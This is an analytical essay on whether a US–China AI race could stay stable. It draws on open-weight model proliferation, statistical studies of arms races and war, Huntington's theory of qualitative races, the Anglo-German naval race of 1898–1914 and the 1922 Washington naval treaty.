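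Close followers can keep a leader from slowing down. A company with a ten-year lead can pause and stay ahead, but one with a six-month lead will expect to lose it by pausing. Governments face the same pressure. Sullivan and Feldman's advice for a world of powerful, easily copied AI is to "race defensively", developing new systems at the frontier while strengthening defenses against them. If two countries both followed this advice, they would keep developing new systems indefinitely.

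However, a follower that depends on the leader's work would also slow down if the leader did. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader pauses. The follower would catch up in six months at its usual speed, but would need a year if it could manage only half that speed without new models to imitate. In the second case, the leader could slow the whole contest while losing less of its lead than the lag suggests. Arbel and Tokson make a version of this argument, that faster American progress brings comparable Chinese systems sooner. The measurements cannot test it because they cover only how fast Chinese laboratories follow a moving leader, not how fast they would advance alone.

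Leaders may respond to copying with secrecy. Restricting access to a model and hiding its reasoning make distillation harder and could lengthen the lead. These measures also make it harder for a rival government to judge the leader's progress, which removes some of the visibility that the argument for a manageable balance depends on.

### Copies outside government control

The rivalry between two governments may be stable even as the same technology makes criminals more dangerous. AISI points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Users can remove its safeguards and run copies where no company can monitor them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Kimi K3 completed AISI's entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active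 defenders.

When software developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described Epoch's finding that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. By AISI's estimate, those with access to the best closed models have four to seven months to look for weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. A government may therefore want rivals to catch up slowly even if it doesn't want to dominate them. Open models help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents in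 July 2026. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Matching a model and using it

A country that matches a rival's AI model within months can still take years to use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganize to use it. An army that acquires a capable AI model still has to connect it to its sensors and weapons, train its officers and decide which orders a machine may give. The "diffusion marathon" in Ding's RAND paper concerns the same problem across a whole economy.

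Computing power matters more at this stage than in copying, because training a model is a single project but every use of it needs chips. On Kahl's figures, American companies control about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If both countries had identical models and devoted the same share of their chips to running them, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. China could offset some of this advantage with more efficient models. AISI estimated that one attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

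## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Even if no country can keep a lead in AI for long, an AI race could end in war. No AI race has ended yet, so the closest evidence comes from earlier races to build up ships, armies and missiles. Since the late 1970s, political scientists have compared disputes between countries that were arming against each other with disputes between countries that were not. War was usually more common after a mutual buildup, but it is much harder to tell whether the buildup helped cause it.

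### Deterrence and provocation

According to deterrence theory, arming prevents war. Two equally strong rivals have little hope of an easy victory, so neither attacks, but a country that falls behind is more likely to be attacked. The opposing theory is that arming provokes war, because it creates a security dilemma and strengthens politicians who favor force. The political scientist John Vasquez treats arms races as one of several "steps to war" that increase mistrust and leave leaders with fewer ways to back down.

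History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* explains that the provocation theory draws on the First World War and deterrence theory on the Second. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, blamed the First World War on the arms race, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament a goal of the League of Nations. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan, which seemed to show that arming too little was the greater danger. Cold War politicians then cited whichever example suited them. Comparing many disputes is a better test, because deterrence theory predicts fewer wars after a mutual buildup and the provocation theory predicts more.

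### Counting disputes and wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a curve to each power's arms spending to smooth out irregular years, then calculated how fast spending was growing before the dispute. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race, but only 3 of the 71 without one.

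Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, criticized both the index and Wallace's coding of the disputes. One problem is that multiplying growth rates can disguise a one-sided buildup. If one country's spending grows by 20 percent a year and the other's by 2 percent, the product is the same as if both grew by about 6.3 percent.

A bigger problem was that Wallace counted each pair of countries in a world war as a separate dispute, even if one of them joined after the war had begun, as the Soviet Union did against Japan in 1945. The two world wars therefore supplied most of his evidence. Diehl's own analysis of major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 found no statistically clear link between arms races and war.

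Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a significant link with every combination, and removing the disputed world-war pairs changed little. The table gives one set of results from each study.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race | Ratio of the two rates |
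|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

Diehl's and Sample's results differ less than their conclusions, since both found that war followed about a quarter of disputes with an arms race. Diehl had only 13 such disputes, and one fewer war would have lowered his rate to 15 percent, close to the 12 percent for disputes without an arms race. Sample had 53, and if arms races and war were unrelated and each dispute were independent of the others, a difference in war rates as large as the one she found would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

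Even on Sample's figures, almost three-quarters of the disputes with an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. An arms race is therefore a poor predictor of war in any particular dispute. But none of the three studies found the lower rate of war that deterrence theory predicts.

### Why the correlation may mislead

A study that looks only at disputes can miss successful deterrence. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are racing and 100 are not. Racing makes most governments cautious, so only 10 of the racing pairs have a serious dispute, compared with 40 of the others. If three of the 10 disputes and six of the 40 lead to war, the racing pairs fight half as many wars, but the study will find that racing doubles the risk that a dispute leads to war, from 15 to 30 percent.

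Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this problem by looking for arms races throughout strategic rivalries, whether or not the rivals were in a dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, stronger evidence against deterrence than the earlier studies had provided.

It still does not show that arming causes war, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm. Suppose that, whether or not they arm, bitter enemies go to war in 25 percent of their disputes and milder rivals in 5 percent. If there are 100 disputes of each kind, and an arms race precedes 80 of the first and 10 of the second, war will follow 23 percent of the disputes with an arms race and 9 percent of those without. These rates are close to Sample's, even though arming has no effect in this invented example.

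There is evidence that countries already at higher risk of war are more likely to enter arms races. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, found that races are most likely when rivals are uncertain about each other and competing over something important. Such rivals would be more likely than most countries to fight even without an arms race.

Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes part of this difference. In a provisional count of 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, 95 came after a mutual buildup, and war followed 20 of them (21 percent). War followed 180 of the other 2,229 (8 percent). The remaining gap may still reflect hostility, because some rivals are more hostile than others and the most hostile may be the ones that arm. Nine-tenths of the wars in this count had no mutual buildup before them.

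Motives are also hard to identify from the data. Ioannis Nioutsikos objects that researchers use rivalry as a stand-in for the motives that make two buildups an arms race. Two rivals may both be modernizing their forces for unrelated reasons. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already asked for studies that relied less on military spending and could establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

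*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) gives deterrence some support. It combines 75 years of data on defense budgets and armed conflict, and finds that higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduced it in the long run. However, one country can raise its spending while its rivals do not, so this result is weak evidence about races in which both sides keep responding to each other.

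Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, conclude from the literature that arms races do not reliably cause war. They think the danger depends on whether the countries are already rivals, whether new weapons favor attack or defense, and whether each country is really responding to the other. They point out that past arms races were most dangerous between rivals, which the United States and China already are. The statistics therefore justify treating a US–China buildup as a warning sign, but they can't show how much danger the buildup itself would add.

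### Huntington's case for qualitative races

The statistical studies mostly measure how fast countries were arming. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that the type of race also mattered. He called a race quantitative if the rivals add more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative if they replace those weapons with more effective ones. He made the oldest version of the optimistic argument, which is that a qualitative race is less likely to end in war.

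Huntington's main reason was that a quantitative race tends to produce a lasting winner. The country with more resources and determination builds a lead that its rival can't close, and the rival may attack before it falls too far behind. In a qualitative race, each new weapon makes the old ones less useful and gives both countries a fresh start. He described such races as "always beginning, never ending" and thought they pushed rivals toward equality.

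He dismissed the fear of a decisive breakthrough as having little basis in recent experience. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and by his account the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. Moving a weapon from design to large-scale use also took years, giving a rival time to learn about it and start its own program.

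Huntington also thought quantitative races were more likely than qualitative ones to lead to war because they put a greater burden on the public. A quantitative race takes more and more money and people from civilian life, so governments stir up hostility toward the enemy to justify the sacrifice. Eventually war may seem no worse than continuing to pay. A qualitative race mostly replaces old equipment, so spending doesn't have to rise. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclad ships were replacing wooden ones.

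The naval rivalry between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866 was his most detailed example. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a steam-powered battleship better than anything Britain had, and Britain needed two years to match it. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships, although Britain still had many more sailing ships. France launched its first ironclad in November 1859, and Britain followed 13 months later. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven, but by 1866 Britain led by 19 to 13. France twice gained a temporary advantage over a richer rival, and the two countries never fought over it.

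Huntington cited the French and German armies, which competed mainly in numbers of soldiers between 1871 and 1914, as an example of a quantitative race. The example fits his theory only partly, because the first phase died down peacefully in the 1890s, while the race that began in 1911 ended in the First World War.

### Testing Huntington's claim

Huntington listed 13 arms races, 12 of which had ended by the time he wrote. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 and added a table classifying each race by type and outcome. In that table, four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the six that were at least partly qualitative.

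Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter. If the type of race made no difference, a split at least this favorable to Huntington would occur about 12 percent of the time. The cases also overlap, since four of the five races that led to war ended in the Second World War. The table lists the Anglo-German naval race as petering out in 1912, although the two countries went to war in 1914.

Huntington also thought that war became less likely the longer a race lasted. He saw the most danger at the start, when the challenged country might attack to stop its rival from catching up. If the challenged country did nothing at first and later rushed to recover its lost position, the challenger might attack to protect its gains. Once both had settled into regular increases, he thought, each could anticipate the other's next move.

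The races in the editor's table that ended in war lasted about five years on average, while those that petered out lasted about 20. This is weak evidence that the danger of war declines as a race goes on, because war cuts a race short. If every race lasted 20 years unless war interrupted it, with a constant 5 percent chance of war each year, the interrupted races would still average less than nine years.

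Huntington's argument supports the optimists' hope that a contest in innovation can remain peaceful, but not the hope of limiting that innovation by agreement. He thought quantitative races were more likely than qualitative ones to reach a definite end, including an arms agreement. He also warned that banning new weapons could make war more likely by pushing rivals to build more of the old ones. A ban on testing intercontinental missiles might be "disastrous", he wrote, if it led to a race in aircraft and bases.

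### From ships and armies to software

An index based on spending could easily miss a qualitative race. British naval spending fell during the ironclad contest, so an index like Wallace's might have recorded no arms race. Some disputes that the studies count as having no arms race may have involved intense technological competition, so the studies' results neither confirm nor refute Huntington's claim.

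An AI arms race would be even harder to detect. Private companies pay for much of AI's development, and their spending does not appear in defense budgets. Kempkey and colleagues also report an objection from the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted the way ships can, and that military spending on it is far too small to qualify as an arms race. A contest in AI could therefore be dangerous and still barely show up in the usual data.

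Governments may misjudge the balance between them even when it depends on things they can count, such as soldiers. In 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Both sides could more easily make this mistake about AI models that a rival keeps secret.

Huntington's reasons apply only partly to AI. The short lags between leading developers fit his view that rivals make similar advances at similar times. But his argument also relied on the years it takes to mass-produce a new weapon, a delay that software mostly avoids. Competition to build data centers is closer to a quantitative race, because it rewards the country that can keep spending and because it could become a growing burden on the public.

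He thought that a country's switch from innovating to mass-producing its existing weapons would be a fairly clear sign that it was preparing for war. A rival might notice new drone factories in time to respond, but it would have much more trouble noticing that a government had moved its chips from training new models to running thousands of copies of a cyberweapon.

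## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1914

Between 1898 and 1914 Germany built a large battle fleet to make Britain, the leading naval power, treat it as an equal. Britain outbuilt Germany, but they still went to war in 1914. The race had no set end point, since each new ship changed the balance only a little and a navy that fell behind could order more. It is a useful test of the argument that continuous AI progress yields a manageable balance, because each side could usually see what the other was building and had time to respond.

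### Tirpitz's plan

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's Imperial Navy Office in 1897. According to his "risk" theory, Germany needed only enough ships to threaten Britain with losses it could not risk, since Britain would have to worry about France and Russia after a battle. Britain would then avoid a fight and make concessions, and might even want Germany as an ally. Tirpitz did not expect to overtake the Royal Navy. The historian Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), gives the target as two German capital ships for every three British ones. Capital ships were the largest warships, battleships and later also battle cruisers, which gave up some armor for speed.

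A German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's could be enough because Britain had an empire to guard. If Britain had 60 battleships and Germany 40, and Britain kept 20 in distant waters, the fleets would meet in the North Sea on equal terms. Seligmann (2016), in *The Anglo-German Naval Race, 1898-1914*, describes how Tirpitz also hoped to compete cheaply. German battleships would fight only in the North Sea, so they could do without long range and comfortable quarters. He also accepted smaller guns and crews made up mostly of conscripts. His plan depended on Britain competing only in the number of battleships, and on battleship design continuing to change slowly.

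The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900, the second of which doubled the planned fleet. Further laws in 1906 and 1908 set the building rate at three and then four capital ships a year, and a fifth law followed in 1912. Because the laws fixed the program years ahead, the Reichstag could not easily cut it, but Britain also knew roughly what to expect.

Tirpitz's assumptions soon failed. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, so the powers that might have exploited its losses became its partners. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, concentrated more of the fleet near home. In 1912 Britain also gave up seeking a decisive battle, according to another article in 1914-1918-online. It chose to blockade Germany from a distance, which a fleet built for battle in the North Sea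 could do little to stop.

While the German fleet was still small, Britain could have destroyed it. German leaders feared a repeat of 1807, when the British attacked neutral Denmark at Copenhagen and seized its fleet. Fisher did suggest such an attack to King Edward VII, who, by Fisher's account, told him he must be mad. Britain never attacked, which supports the optimists, but German fear of an attack still did harm. Seligmann describes the alarm in Germany when a junior British minister boasted that the navy could strike before the enemy had read of the declaration of war.

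### How *Dreadnought* reset the contest

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. Earlier battleships carried both large and medium guns, but *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and steam turbines made it faster than its rivals. A leading reference book of the time rated it as equal to two or three ordinary battleships, but by Seligmann's figures it was only 13 percent heavier and 16 percent more expensive than the *Lord Nelson*, from the previous year's program.

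*Dreadnought* greatly reduced the value of every older battleship. This hurt Germany, which had spent eight years building such ships, but Britain had about twice as many. Nathaniel Barnaby, who directed British warship design in the 1880s, had thought that the country with the largest fleet had the most to lose from innovation and should wait for others to move first.

Fisher disagreed because British shipyards could build more ships than anyone else's, and faster. Under the policy he called "plunging", Britain would wait until a rival had committed itself to a design, then start a ship 50 percent better and finish it just as soon. Germany's first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, almost three years after Britain's. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which connected Germany's Baltic and North Sea bases, and Germany did not finish widening it until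 the summer of 1914.

The later steps were mostly smaller. The next class of British battleships was only 476 tons heavier than *Dreadnought*, but the increases added up. The *Queen Elizabeth*, launched in 1913, was almost 80 percent heavier than *Dreadnought* and cost £3.0 million, compared with £1.8 million. Each increase also raised what Germany had to pay to keep up.

A leader can therefore reduce its own lead by advancing, because the advance makes its older weapons less useful too. This gives a follower the fresh start that Huntington saw in qualitative races. Whether the follower can use it depends on who can produce more of the new weapon. Britain's shipyards kept their value after the new ships made its old ones less useful. Similarly, a new AI model can make its developer's older models obsolete within months, while the developer's chips and data centers remain useful. Fisher's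 argument therefore applies best to a country with far more computing power than its rivals. A country that is ahead only because it has the best current model has more reason to worry, as Barnaby did, that the next advance will erase its lead.

### The scare of 1909

In late 1907 the British Admiralty planned to slow its warship construction, but Germany's 1908 naval law and a series of alarming reports changed its mind. When a shipyard in Danzig asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers, the British naval attaché in Berlin mistakenly reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. The Admiralty came to fear that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and would have 17 dreadnoughts, and possibly 21, by the spring of 1912, but Germany had nine in service by then.

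The opposition and much of the public demanded eight new ships at once, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The Liberal government approved four, with four more if they proved necessary, and then built all eight.

The table counts dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers by year of launch and includes two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. Spending is rounded to the nearest million pounds and covers the financial year beginning in April.

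| Year | British launches | German launches | British total | German total | British naval spending | German naval spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | £31m | £12m |
| 1907 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | £31m | £14m |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 | £32m | £16m |
| 1909 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 | £36m | £20m |
| 1910 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 10 | £40m | £21m |
| 1911 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 14 | £42m | £22m |
| 1912 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 17 | £45m | £23m |
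| 1913 | 5 | 5 | 34 | 22 | £49m | £23m |

The British were wrong about the secret acceleration, but their lead was shrinking, from more than two to one at the end of 1908 to three to two a year later. The extra ships then restored some of it. Britain could also pay for new ships more easily than Germany could, because the Liberals raised taxes in their 1909 "People's Budget", while the German government struggled to find new revenue. By August 1914, according to Bönker, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26.

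Some published ship counts contain errors. In an article for *Finest Hour*, the naval historian John Maurer (2014) takes totals of 29 British and 17 German launches from the *Naval Annual* of 1914. He assigns them to 1908–12, but the British total fits only if the count starts in 1906. Popular accounts contain worse errors. Prasad and Welch, who use the race as an analogy for AI, write that Germany had four dreadnoughts by 1908 and Britain had two, but those are the numbers of battleships launched in that year alone, as listed in the History Learning Site's table. By the end of 1908 Britain had launched six dreadnought battleships and three battle cruisers, and Germany did not yet have any in service. The mistake makes Britain appear to have lost its lead when it was still comfortably ahead.

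### Failed attempts at limits

The most serious talks took place in early 1912. The banker Sir Ernest Cassel went to Berlin first and returned with a friendly letter from Kaiser Wilhelm II and a written statement of German naval policy, which the International Churchill Society (2015) says impressed the British Cabinet. In February the British war minister, Richard Haldane, followed him to discuss a settlement.

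Germany was willing to slow its planned shipbuilding if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain would promise only not to attack Germany without provocation or join others in doing so. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, feared that a promise of neutrality would leave France to face Germany alone. Britain was also already ahead at sea, so it would have given up its freedom to help France in return for a modest saving on ships. It would also have been much harder to check whether the neutrality promise applied than whether Germany had slowed its shipbuilding, because anyone could count battleships but governments at war usually disagree about who the aggressor is.

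The talks also exposed a weakness in measuring naval strength by the number of ships. When Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, received the text of the new German law, its 15,000 extra officers and men worried him more than its few extra battleships. Seligmann explains that the yearly replacement of conscripts left the German fleet ready for war for only about four months a year. The law would keep many more ships ready all year, and Churchill told the Cabinet that Britain would have to prepare for 25 active German battleships instead of 17. A limit on construction alone would not have prevented this increase in readiness. Germany was ultimately unable to recruit enough engineers and petty officers to carry out the plan on time.

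Churchill made his own proposal in March 1912. Britain would build two ships for every one Germany added to its program, but both countries could take a "naval holiday", a year in which neither started any capital ships. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. No treaty was needed, because each country could see whether the other had started building. Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, proposing that Britain drop four ships and Germany two. He estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

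The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. A holiday would have saved money, but it would also have preserved Britain's lead. Cutting five British ships and three German ones from the 1914 totals, for instance, would have left Britain ahead by 40 to 23 instead of 45 to 26. Maurer recounts that Tirpitz also feared a pause would help his opponents in the Reichstag. It could also have put shipyard workers out of work. In Britain, the opposition called the plan unworkable, and Foreign Office officials distrusted any negotiation with Germany.

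In May 1914 Churchill wanted to take a broader plan to the German naval base at Kiel. He hoped to discuss the naval holiday, limits on ship size, smaller fleet concentrations in home waters, and mutual inspections, which he thought would reduce spying and suspicion. Grey and the prime minister refused to let him go.

Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, traces the failure of arms control to the two countries' aims: Britain wanted to remove the German naval threat, and Germany wanted a powerful fleet. Better verification could not have solved that problem. According to the optimistic argument, governments should find limits easier to negotiate when no single step is decisive, but here the small steps still led to a ranking that Britain wanted to keep and Germany wanted to change.

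The governments came closer to a limit without signing anything. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones, roughly the margin Churchill wanted.

### The German turn to the army

From 1912, Germany started two or three capital ships a year instead of four and began expanding its army rapidly. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and crises in Morocco and the Balkans had made a European war seem more likely. A 1913 law added well over 100,000 men to the German army, its largest peacetime increase.

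British scholars have usually taken this change as evidence that Germany knew it could not win at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) points out that the generals had never valued the fleet. They saw it as a drain on men and money, and they gave it no part in their 1914 war plan. Germany's leaders had moved money toward the enemies they considered more urgent, so their retreat from the naval race does not show that they had become more content with the balance of power.

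Competition on land proved more dangerous. Russia planned to complete a large military program by 1917, and German generals argued that Germany would do better to fight before then. Prasad and Welch fear this now-or-never pressure in AI, but the naval race is a poor example of it because the German navy was not ready for war in 1914 and Tirpitz wanted more time. In *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996), David Stevenson gives the land race a larger part in the outbreak of war than the naval race.

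In early 1914, the Anglo-German rivalry looked increasingly stable to anyone who followed only the battleship figures. Two countries could similarly reach a balance in AI models while another contest, such as one over conventional forces near Taiwan, created pressure to strike first.

### Did Britain and Germany manage the race?

There is a good case that Britain and Germany kept their naval race manageable. Britain met the challenge without attacking, and Germany in effect gave up its 2:3 target. The two governments worked together to contain the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and in June 1914 they agreed on a planned railway to Baghdad. British battleships were making a friendly visit to Kiel when an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria. Bönker writes that the naval race was decided almost as soon as it started, that diplomats learned to set it aside, and that it did not cause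 the decision for war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) also plays down German shipbuilding as a reason Britain aligned with France and Russia.

Other historians put more weight on the hostility the race left behind. In *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), Paul Kennedy gave the German fleet a large role in that hostility, and Seligmann writes that the competition poisoned relations between the two countries. Maurer argues that the fleet alienated even British Liberals who disliked military spending. Bönker thinks the race narrowed the room for diplomacy and influenced the British decision to fight. He adds that Britain's success in the race made German leaders panic about losing their place as a world power, which encouraged them to take risks in July 1914.

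The German fleet probably did not create the opposing alliance, since Britain settled its disputes with France and Russia before the scare of 1909, and the agreements mainly concerned colonies. The naval race did more to bind the partners together afterwards. In 1912 Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean to face Germany, while France concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean. This left France's northern coast poorly defended, and many British ministers felt obliged to protect it. On August 2, 1914, the Cabinet promised to do so if the German fleet attacked.

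That promise alone would probably not have brought Britain into the war, because Germany offered to keep its ships away from the French coast. The German invasion of Belgium persuaded most of the undecided ministers. Britain might also have fought without any naval race, since it had long opposed the domination of Europe by one power. The race's most plausible effect was to make neutrality harder to choose. The foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023) stresses that Britain won the battleship competition and war came anyway, which is a fair objection to treating a stable arms balance as a guarantee of peace.

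### Battleships and AI models

Britain had advantages in managing the naval race that a government competing in AI would lack. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch. If a German ship needed 30 months and Britain learned of it six months after work began, a British yard that could build a ship in 24 months would still finish at the same time. A company can train an AI model in months and use it privately before announcing it, so a rival may learn of it only once it is in use. Data centers are more like battleships because they are large and slow to build, but their size does not reveal what the models inside them can do.

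The British forecast of the number of German ships in 1912 was almost double the true figure. The Admiralty knew how many ships German law allowed and had an attaché in Berlin, but it misjudged how fast Germany was building them. A rival's unreleased AI models would be even harder to assess than ships.

Politicians and newspapers could also compare the two navies by a single measure they understood, the number of capital ships. The dispute over readiness showed that this measure was imperfect, but it let Churchill set a ratio and Tirpitz accept it. AI has no equivalent, since a ratio of scores on a general index would mean little.

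The agreed measure could also lead both sides to invest in the wrong weapon. The two battle fleets fought only one major engagement in the First World War, at Jutland in 1916, and it was inconclusive. German submarines, which the pre-war counts left out, threatened Britain's supplies far more. The ChinaTalk article acknowledges that navies had invested too little in submarines.

In one respect, AI may be easier to keep in balance than battleships were. Germany had to build every ship itself, however much it learned about *Dreadnought*, whereas AI developers can learn from a rival's released model or steal a finished one. But faster copying would not have removed the disagreement that defeated the naval talks, because neither side's position depended on how quickly Germany could catch up. Britain imported more than half of its food, so it thought its survival depended on staying ahead. Germany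 would not accept permanent second place.

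## The interwar naval treaties, 1922–1936

Britain and Germany failed to limit their fleets before 1914, but the leading naval powers agreed on limits several times between 1922 and 1936, even though warships were still improving. Their treaties capped features that outsiders could count or estimate, such as the number of ships, their tonnage and the size of their guns. These limits stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but much of the competition moved to other weapons.

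### The Washington terms

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning a new generation of larger capital ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates to a conference in Washington that November by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap or stop building. Three months later the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these ceilings:

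| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The ceilings on each fleet's total tonnage therefore allowed the United States and Britain 15 ships of the maximum size each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

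With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed to start no capital ships until November 1931. The treaty named the capital ships each navy could keep, including 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese ships. Navies had six months to make the first group of surplus ships useless for war, for example by removing their guns and ammunition, and another year to finish disposing of them. *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides by the wargaming group Admiralty Trilogy, puts the total to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons.

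The negotiators expected technology to change. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but in most cases it could not fit bigger guns. The United States promised to call a conference after eight years to consider "technical and scientific developments". Any party could end the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice.

### Why the powers agreed

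The most important reason was cost. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took up almost a third of the national budget. Britain's economy shrank by almost 10 percent in 1921. The United States could afford a race, but Congress did not want to pay for one. President Harding privately threatened to build anyway if the talks failed: "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Japanese naval officials told their delegation that Japan could not compete with American numbers. The prospect of losing an expensive race led Britain and Japan to negotiate, whereas in the optimistic argument about AI, low pressure makes bargaining easier.

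Battleships were also easy to count. The treaty provided for no inspections, but the parties promised to tell each other the size of each replacement ship and when they started and finished it. They still argued over the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished. Japan insisted that it was complete. According to the history site Naval Gazing (2018), the compromise let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States finish two similar ships and Britain build two new ones.

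The ratio of Japanese to American strength was harder to settle. Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet needed about a 50 percent advantage over the defender. With 70 percent of American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 43 percent larger than its own, but with 60 percent, it would face one 67 percent larger. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without those bases, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan early in a war.

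Hughes also knew how far Japan would retreat. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, describes a telegram of November 28, 1921, in which Tokyo authorized its delegates to accept 60 percent if pressed. Yardley's codebreakers had translated it by December 2, and Japan gave way about a week later.

The telegram explains why Hughes could hold out for 60 percent. It does not show that codebreaking made the treaty possible, because Tokyo had already decided it would rather accept a worse ratio than have no agreement. The disputed ten percentage points came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. By winning them, Hughes may have made the treaty less durable, because many Japanese officers never forgave the inferior ratio.

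### Competition in other ships

The treaty limited cruisers, the next largest warships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Most British cruisers built during the First World War had displaced only about 4,000 to 5,000 tons. After 1922 the limits became the standard, and navies competed in building these "treaty cruisers". The naval historian Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers.

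According to the historian Sadao Asada, quoted in Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022), Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design and meant these ships to stand in for some of the battleships it could not build. France and Japan also used submarines to compensate for their smaller battle fleets, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers because Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones for the Pacific.

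The treaty encouraged aircraft carriers more directly. It let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, 6,000 more than the normal limit, by converting capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Navies would probably have built large carriers eventually, but the treaty let them get some earlier and more cheaply.

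Designers also looked for advantages in the definitions. The official measure, standard displacement, left out fuel, so a navy could extend a ship's range without using up its tonnage. Britain put all the main guns of the *Nelson*, one of its two new battleships, forward of the bridge, which shortened the area that needed heavy armor. The United States applied the 3,000-ton allowance for improving old ships to its two converted carriers, bringing them to about 36,000 tons each.

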